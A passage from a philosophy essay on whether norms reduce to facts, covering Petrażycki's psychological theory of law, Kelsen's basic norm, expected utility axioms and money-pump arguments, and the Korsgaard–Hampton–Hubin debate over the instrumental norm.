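Petrażycki distinguished norms from emotions. When the thought of lying repels someone, she may judge that one should not lie, and the norm is the content of that judgement. She also acquires a lasting disposition to judge the same way again, which Petrażycki called a conviction. Brożek describes norms as the contents of such convictions and emphasises that they are intellectual, something a person can grasp and think about. Unlike feelings of repulsion, which can only motivate a person in different directions, norms can contradict each other.

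Petrażycki can't say what the woman thinks without using the word "should", so the word remains in his theory, but he uses it only to report her thought. Similarly, an atheist can report that his neighbour believes God forbids lying without committing himself to God's existence or to the prohibition.

An employer may think he must pay his workers on time because the statutes require it, or he may think so regardless of any authority. Petrażycki called the first kind of conviction positive and the second intuitive, and applied the distinction to both law and morality. He called the thing a person appeals to, such as a statute, a custom or a verse of the New Testament, a "normative fact". The name is misleading, because the thing need not exist as long as the person believes in it. Petrażycki held that justice is "nothing but intuitive law", and he thought a theory of natural law was a systematic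 account of its author's own intuitive convictions.

### The tenant's 5,000 rubles

Petrażycki considered a tenant who owes his landlord 5,000 rubles in rent, and asked where the debt is if both men live in the province of Tambov. He answered that it can be found only in the minds of people who think about it. He rejected the views that it is somewhere in Tambov or in the space between the two men, or that there is a duty beside the tenant and a matching right in the landlord's hands or soul.

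The tenant thinks of handing over the money and feels that he must, and that the landlord can demand it. The landlord thinks of the same payment, feels entitled to it, and feels that the tenant is bound to make it. A neighbour who knows about the lease may ascribe the same right and duty to them. These are three experiences in three minds, and there is no separate debt that all three people perceive.

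If so, we need to explain why the debt seems to exist outside anyone's mind. Petrażycki's answer was projection. A hungry man calls a roast appetising as though this were a property of the meat, but the same roast looks disgusting to him when he has eaten too much. Similarly, because the tenant feels bound, he seems to himself to be in a special state of subjection. Petrażycki thought that ethical emotions, unlike hunger, make us imagine things as well as qualities. We say that a debt lies on someone or weighs him down, and the Latin *obligatio* comes from a word for tying, as if there were a rope around the debtor. Fittipaldi objects that Petrażycki never explained why ethical emotions should create imaginary things when other emotions create only imaginary qualities.

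A legal relation in Petrażycki's sense needs only one person to experience it, and the two men can differ in what they experience:

| Situation | Tenant's experience | Landlord's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Both remember the lease | Legal | Legal |
| The tenant falsely believes there is a lease, and the landlord doesn't | Legal | None |
| The tenant feels bound but thinks the landlord has no claim, and the landlord disagrees | Moral | Legal |
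| Both have forgotten a valid lease that lies in a drawer | None | None |

The last row is the hardest to accept. The convictions no longer exist, whereas they would if both men were only asleep. If the landlord's daughter found the lease, she would say that the tenant had owed the money all along. On Petrażycki's theory, she is now projecting a duty onto the past, although most of us would say she had discovered a duty that already existed.

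Petrażycki left the lease to legal dogmatics, the discipline in which lawyers work out what the official law requires. There it matters a good deal whether anyone signed. But a psychological theory that leaves this question to lawyers hasn't reduced what they are talking about when they say that the tenant owes 5,000 rubles.

Cotterrell describes a related worry of Pitirim Sorokin, a sociologist who had studied under Petrażycki. Sorokin asked why people go on accepting a state they despise if its power exists only in their legal convictions. The obvious answer is fear. But on Petrażycki's account, a person who obeys out of fear isn't having a legal experience, so much of what keeps a state going would lie outside his theory of law.

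### Whether duties survive the theory

Petrażycki compared belief in external duties to the belief that the sun goes round the earth. The comparison suggests that he was an eliminativist about duties as people ordinarily conceive of them. On this view, the tenant's debt doesn't exist if a debt has to exist independently of what anyone thinks. But he was a reductionist about law, which he redefined as a class of experiences that certainly do occur. The two positions can be consistent, just as an astronomer can deny that the sun goes round the earth and still explain the sunrise.

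Woleński offers another reading, of Petrażycki as a moderate emotivist, close to the expressivism that Hart's remarks also allow. On that reading the tenant makes no mistake when he says "I must pay", because he isn't describing anything. Fittipaldi cites a later text in which Petrażycki called such judgements erroneous if people make them as though duties existed outside the mind. Fittipaldi thinks people mostly do make them that way, which favours the eliminativist reading, at least of what most people say about their debts.

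Czesław Znamierowski, a Polish philosopher of law, argued in 1922 that Petrażycki's theory was untenable because Petrażycki couldn't state it without speaking of rights and obligations as if they existed. Petrażycki had admitted the difficulty, and said that to begin from scientific psychology would be to "speak in an incomprehensible language". Fittipaldi thinks it's fair to demand that the theory be stated without such language, and that this can be done. For instance, instead of saying that payment ends the debtor's obligation, we can say that it ends some or all of the participants' belief that the obligation exists. Such translations are clumsy, and Fittipaldi uses the ordinary words for convenience. But if the translations work, Petrażycki's talk of obligations in describing people's minds doesn't show that he relied on any norm.

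### Predicting what a law will do

Petrażycki also wanted to change the law. As a young man in Germany, he had joined the debate over the draft civil code. Woleński reports that he criticised the draft for ignoring economic needs and people's actual convictions. He later proposed a science of legal policy, whose task was the "scientifically justified prediction of the effects of enacting legal provisions".

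The psychology makes such predictions possible because law works through motives. A statute can arouse or suppress a motive immediately, and over time it can strengthen some dispositions and weaken others. In one of Petrażycki's historical examples, reported by Dąbrowski, early law used very harsh means against people who didn't meet their obligations, because few people then felt strongly that they should. As that feeling grew, the sanctions became milder. A legislator who knew how strong this feeling was among tenants could judge how severely to treat those who fell behind with the rent. He could also ask whether a severe law would make them feel bound to pay or only make them fear the bailiff.

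Petrażycki applied the same reasoning to socialism. According to Woleński, he predicted that complete public ownership would lead people to neglect property and waste a great deal, because such ownership conflicted with their basic convictions about who is entitled to what. Woleński thinks the history of the communist states confirmed this prediction. Whether or not it did, the prediction is a claim about causes, so someone who wanted to bring about waste could also have used it.

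So far this resembles what Holmes's lawyer does for the bad man. The client already knows what he wants, and the lawyer tells him what will follow from each course of action. A legislator might likewise bring his own ends to the expert in legal policy. If Petrażycki had stopped there, his legal policy would have needed at most the instrumental norm. Brożek's charge that the legislator escapes the theory concerns this norm, since Petrażycki's legislator applies rules of instrumental rationality while ordinary people follow their emotions. But Petrażycki also told the legislator what to aim at.

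### The ideal of love

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Petrażycki, Leon (1867–1931)* (1998) describes his legal policy as social engineering directed at love, by which he meant active concern for the good of all people and even of animals. This ideal excludes the selfishness of individuals, classes, nations and states. It also requires more than good behaviour, because Petrażycki wanted people to be so disposed that they could hardly help acting kindly. Once they were, he thought, law would lose its point and even become "psychologically impossible".

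He presented this as something legislators are bound to pursue. Dąbrowski quotes him writing about the highest good that "we are obliged to seek" in politics. The quotation doesn't read like a report of what legislators happen to want, and many legislators in 1900 wanted national power or the security of property.

Petrażycki did not defend the ideal of love, since he called it an axiom of practical reason that neither needs a proof nor could have one. Suppose someone argued that legislators should promote love because it makes people happy or prosperous. That argument would make love a means to happiness or prosperity, when it was supposed to show that love is the ultimate aim.

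The argument shows, at most, that nobody can defend an ultimate end by showing that it serves some other end. This is true of any ultimate end, so a nationalist could equally say that his country's greatness is an axiom, and that defending it by its benefits would treat it as a mere means. To choose between him and Petrażycki, a legislator needs another kind of argument, or has to find one of the axioms self-evident. Petrażycki evidently expected people to find his own axiom self-evident.

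Woleński's account suggests that Petrażycki also thought societies were already developing towards the ideal and that law adapts to social needs, largely without anyone intending it. He believed that people mostly have no doubt about what deserves attraction or repulsion, and he hoped to revive natural law by basing it on people's actual motives rather than eternal principles. These claims are partly factual, so evidence bears on them. Zyzik (2015), in *Social Ideal in Leon Petrażycki's Legal Policy*, finds that modern research on evolution and primates seems to confirm some of the assumptions behind the ideal but also severely restricts it.

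If development does tend towards love, a legislator who wants that outcome has reason to be hopeful, but one who wants to slow the process learns only that this will be difficult. Petrażycki needs the axiom again to tell the second legislator that he ought to help the process along. Woleński's claim that love eliminates whatever causes justified repulsion also depends heavily on what counts as "justified", since one man's emotion can repel him from foreigners as strongly as another's repels him from fraud.

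Petrażycki therefore keeps a substantive norm about ends as well as any norm about means. Whether this norm is objective is less clear. He could apply his theory to himself and say that his axiom is an intuitive conviction, and that when he thinks of a society ruled by love he is strongly drawn to it and feels bound to promote it. This would leave no unexplained norm in the psychology. Legal policy would then be useful advice to people who share his conviction. But Petrażycki could no longer say that legislators who lack the conviction are overlooking an end they are obliged to seek, unless he meant only to express his own attitude. His use of the word "axiom" suggests that he meant to do more than express an attitude.

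### Kelsen and the norms that come only from norms

Woleński reports that people in interwar Poland esteemed Petrażycki highly but rated Hans Kelsen higher, probably because Kelsen's theory seemed more useful for drafting the new state's legal codes. Unlike Petrażycki, Kelsen held that an "ought" can come only from another "ought", so no fact, whether about minds or courts, can by itself show that anyone ought to do anything.

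Suppose the tenant asks Kelsen why he has to pay. Kelsen would answer that the contract binds him because the civil code makes contracts binding. Neither the tenant's feeling of being bound nor the prospect of the bailiff would answer the question. The code gets its validity from higher law, as the Oxfordshire by-law did in Hart's example, and the chain continues up to a constitution that no earlier law authorised. Hart ended his chain with the practice of officials, but Kelsen thought a practice was just another fact. He held that anyone who treats the constitution as binding presupposes a basic norm, roughly that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes.

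Kelsen did not, however, think that lawyers could presuppose such a norm for any constitution they liked. He accepted that a legal order is valid only while it is by and large effective, meaning that people mostly obey it and officials mostly apply it. This condition lets facts back in. Writing V for the validity of the order, B for the validity of its basic norm and E for the order's effectiveness, Kelsen's position is that V holds only if both B and E do:

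V → (B ∧ E)

So if E is false, V is also false. A fact can therefore be enough to make a legal order invalid, though no fact is enough to make one valid.

Suppose a revolutionary government abolishes private landlords, and within a year its courts are working and people obey them. A former landlord still has his lease. On Kelsen's view, the old legal order has lost its validity because it is no longer effective, so the landlord can't rely on it, which explains why the new courts will turn him away. But if he hasn't changed his mind about anything, then on Petrażycki's view he has the same legal experience as before, with the old code as its normative fact, and that explains why he feels robbed when they do.

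Kelsen could still say that effectiveness is a condition of validity without being the reason for it, just as a match needs oxygen to burn but lights because someone strikes it. This lets him keep his claim that an "ought" never follows from facts alone, since the formula doesn't let anyone infer V from E, but it doesn't show that a theory of validity can do without facts.

Effectiveness may matter because the basic norm itself requires people to obey the first constitution of whatever order is by and large effective. In that case the fact of effectiveness only determines which order the norm applies to, and every "ought" still comes from another. But the content of the basic norm is then definite and disputable, since it requires people to obey whoever is generally obeyed. Supporters of the old government would reject it. Kelsen could not defend it by a higher norm, because there isn't one,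 and he did not claim that it was self-evident or that anyone had to accept it. He said only that lawyers presuppose it when they treat the law as binding. The landlord can decline to presuppose it, and nothing in Kelsen's theory shows that this would be a mistake.

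## Decision theory from 1926 to 1954: utility as description and as norm

Holmes's bad man and Petrażycki's legislator both have to choose means to their ends, usually without being sure what will happen. Between 1926 and 1954 the philosopher Frank Ramsey, the mathematician John von Neumann, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the statistician Leonard Savage gave an exact account of such choices. Their work should interest reductionists because it seems to use facts about what a person prefers to explain instrumental rationality, which critics say reductionists leave unreduced.

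The account starts from a rule like the one behind the merchant's arithmetic in the brewer's case. She multiplied each sum of money by its probability and added the results. Expected utility theory does the same with utilities, which are numbers that stand for how much a person wants each outcome:

EU(act) = Σ p(o) × U(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o if she performs the act, and U(o) is the utility of o for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that a decision-maker ought to maximise expected utility. So the theory, as philosophers usually state it, contains an "ought". It also needs a way of finding the probabilities and utilities.

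### Measuring what a person wants

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that such numbers existed. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains their worry with a person who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. We can give the three drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 0 and −8, and both sets fit her choices. But the two sets rank a coin toss between tea and milk differently. On the first, the toss is worth 2, the same as coffee, and on the second it is worth 46, far more than coffee. If nothing favours one set over the other, it makes no sense to tell her to maximise average utility.

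In 1926, Ramsey solved this problem by looking at how people choose when they are uncertain. He assumed that people do what they think is most likely to get them what they want, which he admitted was only an approximation. He looked for something a person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. If she doesn't mind whether she gets the better of two prizes on heads or on tails, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Her choices between bets on the coin then show how much she wants various things, and once we know that, we can use her other bets to work out how strongly she believes other things.

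At first Ramsey took this to be psychology. But in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, he gave up the psychological reading of probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and, with Morgenstern, published a simpler version in 1944 that takes the probabilities as known. Suppose the woman with the umbrella would most like to walk dry with her hands free, and would least like to get wet. We give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0, which is as arbitrary as using 0 for the freezing point of water. We offer her a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.8, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

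We can now predict what she will do on other days. If the chance of rain is 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6, so she will carry it. She will leave it behind only when the chance of rain falls below 0.2. In 1954 Savage extended the method to cases where no forecaster supplies the probabilities, by inferring both her utilities and how likely she thinks rain is from her preferences among acts.

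Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximising expected utility in the eighteenth century. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's later hypothesis as formally identical to his but somewhat different in interpretation. Bernoulli explained which gambles a person takes by the value of money to him, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences among gambles. On their approach, the figure of 0.8 summarises the woman's preferences and need not measure any further quantity in her mind.

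### The axioms and the theorem

The method works only if a person's preferences fit together in certain ways. Let A ≻ B mean that she prefers A to B, A ~ B that she is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B that she either prefers A to B or is indifferent. Let pA + (1 − p)C be a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. A, B and C can themselves be lotteries.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
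|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Exactly one of A ≻ B, B ≻ A, A ~ B | She can rank any two options |
| Transitivity | If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C; likewise for ~ | Her rankings never run in a circle |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C | Other things can outweigh a small enough chance of any outcome |
| Independence | For any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing the same third option into both sides changes nothing |
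| Reduction | If two lotteries give the same rewards with the same overall probabilities, she is indifferent between them | She doesn't care how many stages a lottery has |

Many writers list only the first four, because they define a lottery by its overall probabilities and then don't need Reduction.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function U such that

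U(A) > U(B) if and only if A ≻ B, and

U(pA + (1 − p)B) = pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B).

The second line means that the utility of a lottery is its expected utility. They also proved that U is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that works has the form xU + y, with x greater than 0. This is a representation theorem, so we can describe anyone who satisfies the axioms as maximising expected utility.

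The axioms do exclude some people. Suppose the woman would rather walk without the umbrella if she were certain to stay dry, but won't accept any risk of getting wet, however small, to be rid of it. She violates Continuity, and no number can represent her utility for carrying the umbrella, because it would have to be less than 1 but greater than every number less than 1.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of preferences that violate Independence. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, of $1 million be u, and of $3 million be 1. Her first preference requires that u > 1/2. Her second requires that 1/3 >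 2u/3, and therefore that u < 1/2, so no utility function fits both preferences.

### Where the "ought" goes

For someone who satisfies the axioms, maximising expected utility is just having coherent preferences and acting on them. The axioms and the theorem contain no normative words. So if taking the means to one's ends is the same as maximising expected utility, the reductionist seems to have reduced instrumental rationality to facts about preference.

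But von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, a certain function exists. It doesn't follow that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, though people easily slip into thinking so. The Alignment Forum's *expected utility*, a short entry on a website about AI safety, wrongly reports the theorem as stating that a rational agent "ought to have preferences that maximize his total utility".

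*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a more careful version, which reduces the claim that people ought to rank lotteries by expected utility to the claim that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. This uses mathematics to reduce one norm to another. The argument for maximising expected utility needs the premises that a rational agent satisfies the axioms and that the function we have constructed is the agent's true utility function, not just a convenient way of encoding her choices.

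The problem arises with the woman who hates getting wet but sees the umbrella and leaves without it. If we infer her utilities from her choices alone, we have to revise the figure of 0.8, and she then counts as having maximised expected utility. If we have other evidence of what she wants, such as her complaints on wet days, we can say that her choice did not match her preferences. But that mismatch alone does not establish that she was at fault.

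### The professor and the dean

Philosophers use money-pump arguments to supply what is missing, by trying to show that people who violate an axiom will, in some possible situation, pay money and get nothing in return. In Gustafsson's main example, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank outweighs the extra $500 each time. But she prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. No utility function fits these preferences, since U(A) would have to be greater than itself.

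She starts with A, and the dean charges her 1 for each swap to a contract she prefers.

| She holds | She swaps it for | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 |
| C | B | 2 |
| B | A | 3 |

After three swaps she has the contract she started with and has lost 3. (In Gustafsson's version the dean charges $20 per swap, so the professor loses $60.) The dean can then offer her C again.

She might escape by thinking ahead. If she knows that she would pay to swap B for A at the end, she can see that accepting B would leave her with A after paying 3 in total. She prefers to stop at C, having paid 1 for a contract she likes better than the one she had.

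Gustafsson replies with a different series of offers, which the dean announces in advance. The dean will first offer to let her keep A and leave for a fee of 1. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B, and if she refuses again, A for C. She would accept C at the last offer, so refusing B means ending up with C, and she would therefore take B. This means that she will end up with B if she refuses to pay. As long as she prefers A to B by more than the fee, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by turning down all three offers.

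### What the professor did wrong

The obvious answer is that she has paid to end up with A, and by her own standards that is worse than having A and the money. This is a fact about her preferences. To call it a failure of rationality, we also need the norm that she ought not to act against her own ends, which is the instrumental norm or something close to it. Gustafsson makes this assumption explicit in his Principle of Unexploitability, which says that rationality requires one not to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. He can assume this because he wants to derive some requirements of rationality from others, but a reductionist can't use his argument to derive a norm from facts alone.

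The reductionist could say that the professor's failure is only that she ends up with less of what she wants. This is consistent and gives her a motive to change if she minds the loss. But it makes the importance of transitive preferences depend on how often people meet such deans. Most of us never do, and sorting out her preferences might take the professor time and worry that she values at more than 3.

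Gustafsson understands the argument differently. He thinks the pump reveals a fault in the structure of the person's preferences that was there before she met the dean. He isn't trying to show that preferences without cycles are useful, and he thinks it irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet an exploiter, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on the situation she is in.

If so, the complaint is about consistency, and it needs its own defence. Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, which is a good reason to avoid them if one wants the truth. But preferences aren't true or false in that way, and there is no contradiction in saying that the professor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever contract she picks, she prefers another. That is awkward for her, but if we say it matters because she will be dissatisfied, we are appealing to her ends again.

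### An agent who doesn't mind

Suppose the professor hears all this, keeps her preferences, and regards an occasional loss of 3 as unimportant. How we can answer her depends on what we take the axioms to be.

One might hold that the axioms describe what it is to have preferences at all. Christine Korsgaard later made a related claim about what it is to have an end. On this constitutive reading, the professor has no preferences among the three contracts, just as someone who moves chess pieces at random isn't playing chess, so she violates no norm. This would suit a reductionist, but it is hard to believe that she has no preferences among them. The dean predicted every swap because he knew what she preferred, and we normally attribute preferences to people because doing so explains what they do. If we say instead that a person must satisfy the axioms most of the time to have any preferences,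 then she can have one cycle and still have preferences, and we have given her no reason to remove the cycle. Even if she has no preferences among the contracts, it doesn't follow that she ought to acquire some.

It is also surprisingly hard to show that anyone has cyclic preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a man who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather go to Rome than to the mountains, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go to the mountains than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home and staying at home out of cowardice count as the same option.

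The professor could do the same. If A-after-three-swaps is a different outcome from A-untouched, she may have paid 3 for something she values. Gustafsson recognises that if we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, every violation disappears. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. That rule uses a normative idea, so on his account we need a norm to decide whether she has violated the axiom. A reductionist could instead distinguish outcomes by whatever differences she actually cares about, but then very few people would ever violate an axiom.

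Many economists treat the theory as a modelling device and make no normative claim. In their view the professor has done nothing wrong. Her behaviour only shows that the model doesn't fit her, and an economist who studies people like her should choose a different one. This position doesn't seem to rely on the instrumental norm, and it gives the reductionist all he needs if he only wants to describe people. But he then has no advice for the professor if she asks what to do.

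Describing someone as maximising utility may also be less informative than it seems. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that we can describe many kinds of behaviour as maximising some utility function, including that of an "agent" that does nothing. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a person's behaviour is as consistent with her trying to frustrate her preferences as with her trying to satisfy them. To infer what she wants from what she does, a modeller has to assume that she tends to pursue what she wants. That assumption is descriptive instrumental rationality, which a reductionist can accept, but the modeller doesn't get it from the data.

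Suppose, finally, that the axioms are basic norms that need no further support. Then the professor is at fault whether she minds or not, and the critic of reductionism has the objective norm he wanted. But it is unclear what he can say to people who don't accept it. Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he had at first violated his own theory in a problem devised by the French economist Allais. People first choose between a certain prize and a gamble that will probably pay the same prize, but may pay a much larger one or nothing. They then choose again after the same large chance of the smaller prize is removed from both options. Independence requires the same preference each time, but many people switch, as Savage did. After setting out the prizes in a table, he changed one of his choices and decided that he had corrected an error. Allais saw no error. If the norm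 is basic, Savage had nothing further to cite, just as Petrażycki had nothing to cite against a legislator who didn't find the ideal of love self-evident.

Independence is also not obviously part of the instrumental norm. The person who takes the certain million wants to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and her choice achieves that. If she is still at fault, the norm the reductionist has left unreduced is about how preferences should fit together, rather than the instrumental norm that critics usually name.

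Defenders of basic norms also disagree about which ones are basic. Someone may be unable to compare an apple with an orange, so that she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. If she were indifferent, a slight bruise on the apple would make her prefer the orange, but it doesn't. She might therefore swap a good apple for an orange, and then the orange for a bruised apple. Gustafsson uses cases like this to argue for Completeness. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, Thornley has replied that she can protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that only the options still open to her should affect her choice. Anyone who defends Completeness this way therefore has to defend that assumption too, and it is a further norm.

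### Where preferences come from

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still want terrible things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside questions about appropriate values. A legislator who wants national greatness and one who wants a society ruled by love can both have complete and transitive preferences, and the theory gives no grounds for favouring either. It also provides no answer for the woman who asked why her dislike of getting wet should matter, since it takes her dislike as given and concerns what would serve it.

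Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a deeper problem than any dispute over the axioms. They argue that expected utility theory contains no account of where preferences can or should come from, and no way to judge whether the theory itself is relevant to a decision. They also think preferences aren't fundamental. In their model of human decisions, people evaluate their options under separate concepts, such as whether an action is helpful, then weigh the results against each other where they can, and only then form a preference and act.

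If they are right, a reductionist who explains reasons by preferences may have the order backwards. The woman who promised to keep a child dry prefers to carry the umbrella because of her promise, so it would be odd to cite that preference to explain why the promise counts in favour of carrying it. The reductionist can reply that the model describes how people come to prefer things, so its reasons are motivating reasons, and he never denied that a promise can motivate someone. But he can no longer end his explanation with preferences. He has to say which facts make the promise count in favour of carrying the umbrella, and the utility function he constructed from her choices doesn't contain those facts.

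## The debate from 1997 to 2001: is taking the means to one's ends an objective norm?

Philosophers who explain reasons by desires or preferences usually regard the instrumental norm as the unproblematic part of their theory. According to Jollimore's *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (2005), almost everybody grants that a person has a reason to do what would serve her goals, but many people who agree that morality requires an action want to hear something more before they grant that she has a reason to do it. In 1997 and 1998, Christine Korsgaard, Jean Hampton and James Dreier each argued that the instrumental norm can't itself rest on a desire. Donald Hubin replied in 2001 that it doesn't have to rest on anything.

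### What Humeans hold

Philosophers call the theory under attack Humean, after David Hume. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) separates two claims in it. The first is that reasons pass from ends to means, so that a woman who has a reason to stay dry has a reason to carry the umbrella that would keep her dry. Hubin considers this uncontroversial. The second is that all her reasons originate in her desires, her values or other states of mind that she might not have had. Humeans and their critics disagree about the second.

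If the Humean is right, an objective norm seems unnecessary, because the woman has a reason to carry the umbrella only as long as she dislikes getting wet. Kant called a command that depends on a person's ends in this way a hypothetical imperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of telling someone who intends to go to law school to take the admission test. If she drops that plan, the command no longer applies to her. A categorical imperative, such as the command to help someone drowning nearby, applies to her whatever she intends. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, describes one kind of Humean as trying to show that moral reasons are not categorical in the way that moral rationalists require.

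Hume himself may have held a more radical view. He thought that only beliefs can be reasonable or unreasonable, because only beliefs can be true or false. Korsgaard and Hampton both read him as denying that there are any requirements of practical reason, even one to take the means to one's ends. John Broome described a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. Most Humeans would like to call this man irrational, but on Korsgaard and Hampton's reading Hume can't, because the man has no false beliefs.

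To do so they need a principle, and there are two common ways of stating it. Let G mean that a person intends some goal, N that she believes she must intend a certain means to reach it, M that she intends the means, and O that something ought to be the case:

(G ∧ N) → O(M)

O((G ∧ N) → M)

Suppose a tyrant intends to stay in power and believes he must have his rival killed to do so. The upper formula implies that he ought to intend the killing, which few people accept. The lower one implies only that he ought to intend the killing, give up his goal or change his belief. Unlike the command to take the admission test, the lower formula applies to everyone, whatever their goals. The upper formula is also meant to hold for everyone, although the "ought" in it depends on having a goal. So on either version the critic can ask the Humean which of the tyrant's desires makes the principle itself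 binding on him.

### Korsgaard and the norm that nobody could break

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, noted that most philosophers took the instrumental principle for granted and had said nothing about why it binds us. Her argument against the Humean starts from the premise that a norm must be able to guide people, which she thought it can do only if they can violate it. But in her reading, Hume identified a person's end with what he wants most, and took what he does as the criterion of what he wants most. On that view, nobody can violate the instrumental principle. If a woman who hates getting wet leaves the house without her umbrella, we have to conclude that staying dry wasn't what she wanted most.

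Decision theorists have the same problem if they infer preferences from choices alone. Hubin compares such a theory to the king in *The Little Prince*, who is never disobeyed because he commands only what will happen anyway. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king checks an almanac and promises to command one at the time it lists.

Hubin doubts that a norm must be one that people can violate. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, volunteers thought they were giving electric shocks to someone who received none. A volunteer might have refused to go on because he thought it wrong to harm the innocent. That norm would have guided him, although he couldn't have harmed the man whatever he did. Hubin objects to the king's commands because the king fits them to what he expects people to do. Once the requirement is amended to exclude such commands, Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that a principle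 which merely follows behaviour isn't a norm.

The Humean therefore has to distinguish a person's ends from what she actually does. Korsgaard thought there were two ways to do this, both of which lead beyond instrumental rationality. The Humean could count as ends only the things a person has reason to want, but then he is judging ends by reason, which Humeans say can't be done. Or he could distinguish what she "really" wants from what she is in fact going to pursue, but then, Korsgaard argued, he has to add that people ought to pursue what they really want.

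Hubin chooses the second way, and uses it to show that Humean advice needn't be trivial. His example is Amelia, who keeps saying things that provoke her overbearing mother. She doesn't want the conflict, so a Humean can advise her to stop. Suppose Amelia then controls herself because she thinks harmony will lead to a healthier relationship, which is what she wants most. If only standing up to her mother would achieve that, the Humean can tell her that harmony is the wrong thing to pursue. He can even criticise one of her ultimate ends. If a healthy relationship is unattainable, and Amelia can't stop wasting effort on it while she values it for its own sake, she has an instrumental reason to stop valuing it, unless the drawbacks of doing so are too great.

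The Humean can't tell Amelia that her end is bad in itself. Hubin replies that a critic who demands this has assumed that the Humean theory is false. This seems right, and it answers the charge of triviality without introducing an objective norm. Amelia's friends could notice the difference between what she wants and what she does. But that difference doesn't explain why acting against what she wants is a fault in her. A further part of Korsgaard's argument addresses this.

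### Whether means need required ends

Korsgaard accused the Humean of going beyond his theory when he says that people ought to pursue what they really want. Hubin found this puzzling, since that is just what the theory says. He concluded that she had a different worry, unrelated to violations, which was that if reasons only pass from ends to means, there must already be reasons for the ends. Korsgaard made this explicit in the abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, where she held that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless normative principles direct us to adopt certain ends. She therefore thought it incoherent to hold that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason.

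Korsgaard herself explains the principle by saying that to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means to it. A person who fails to take the means still wills the end, but has broken her commitment. On this account, the man on the windowsill is breaking a commitment of his own. The account isn't a reduction, though, because Korsgaard described willing an end as "an essentially first-personal and normative act". A reductionist would still have to say what a commitment is without using normative words.

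The encyclopedia reports R. Jay Wallace's objection that people sometimes have ends in which they see nothing good. A smoker may intend to have another cigarette while thinking that there is nothing to be said for it. If he then can't be bothered to look for his matches, he seems instrumentally irrational, though he never prescribed the cigarette to himself. Korsgaard also argued that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression divert him never really wills anything, and so doesn't exist as an agent. But a person who forgoes the means to her end once is in no danger of this, so the argument doesn't explain what is wrong with doing so once. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that Korsgaard's use of Kant confuses instrumental norms with moral ones by tracing hypothetical and categorical imperatives to the same source.

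Korsgaard's claim that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if those ends are themselves required also assumes that an end can give someone a reason only if there is a reason for the end. A Humean may reject this assumption, and Hubin's reply, discussed below, is largely a rejection of it.

### Hampton and the same authority twice

Hampton (1998), in *The Authority of Reason*, addressed people who reject moral norms because they think science has no place for them. They accept only reasons that work through a person's desires. Hampton argued that we can't understand even these reasons without appealing to objective authority. One chapter is titled "Why instrumental reasoning isn't instrumental".

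Suppose two friends see a man buying cigarettes. One tells him that it is wrong to smoke near his small daughter, and the other reminds him that he intends to quit. He tells both, "I don't care." If he means that he no longer wants to quit, the second friend will withdraw the remark. But if he still wants to quit and just doesn't care about taking the means to what he wants, the second friend will say that he is being irrational whether he cares or not. This is very like the first friend's position, that smoking near his daughter is wrong whether he cares or not, which naturalists find mysterious. Hampton concluded that naturalists must give up both moral norms and the norm of taking the means to one's ends, or neither.

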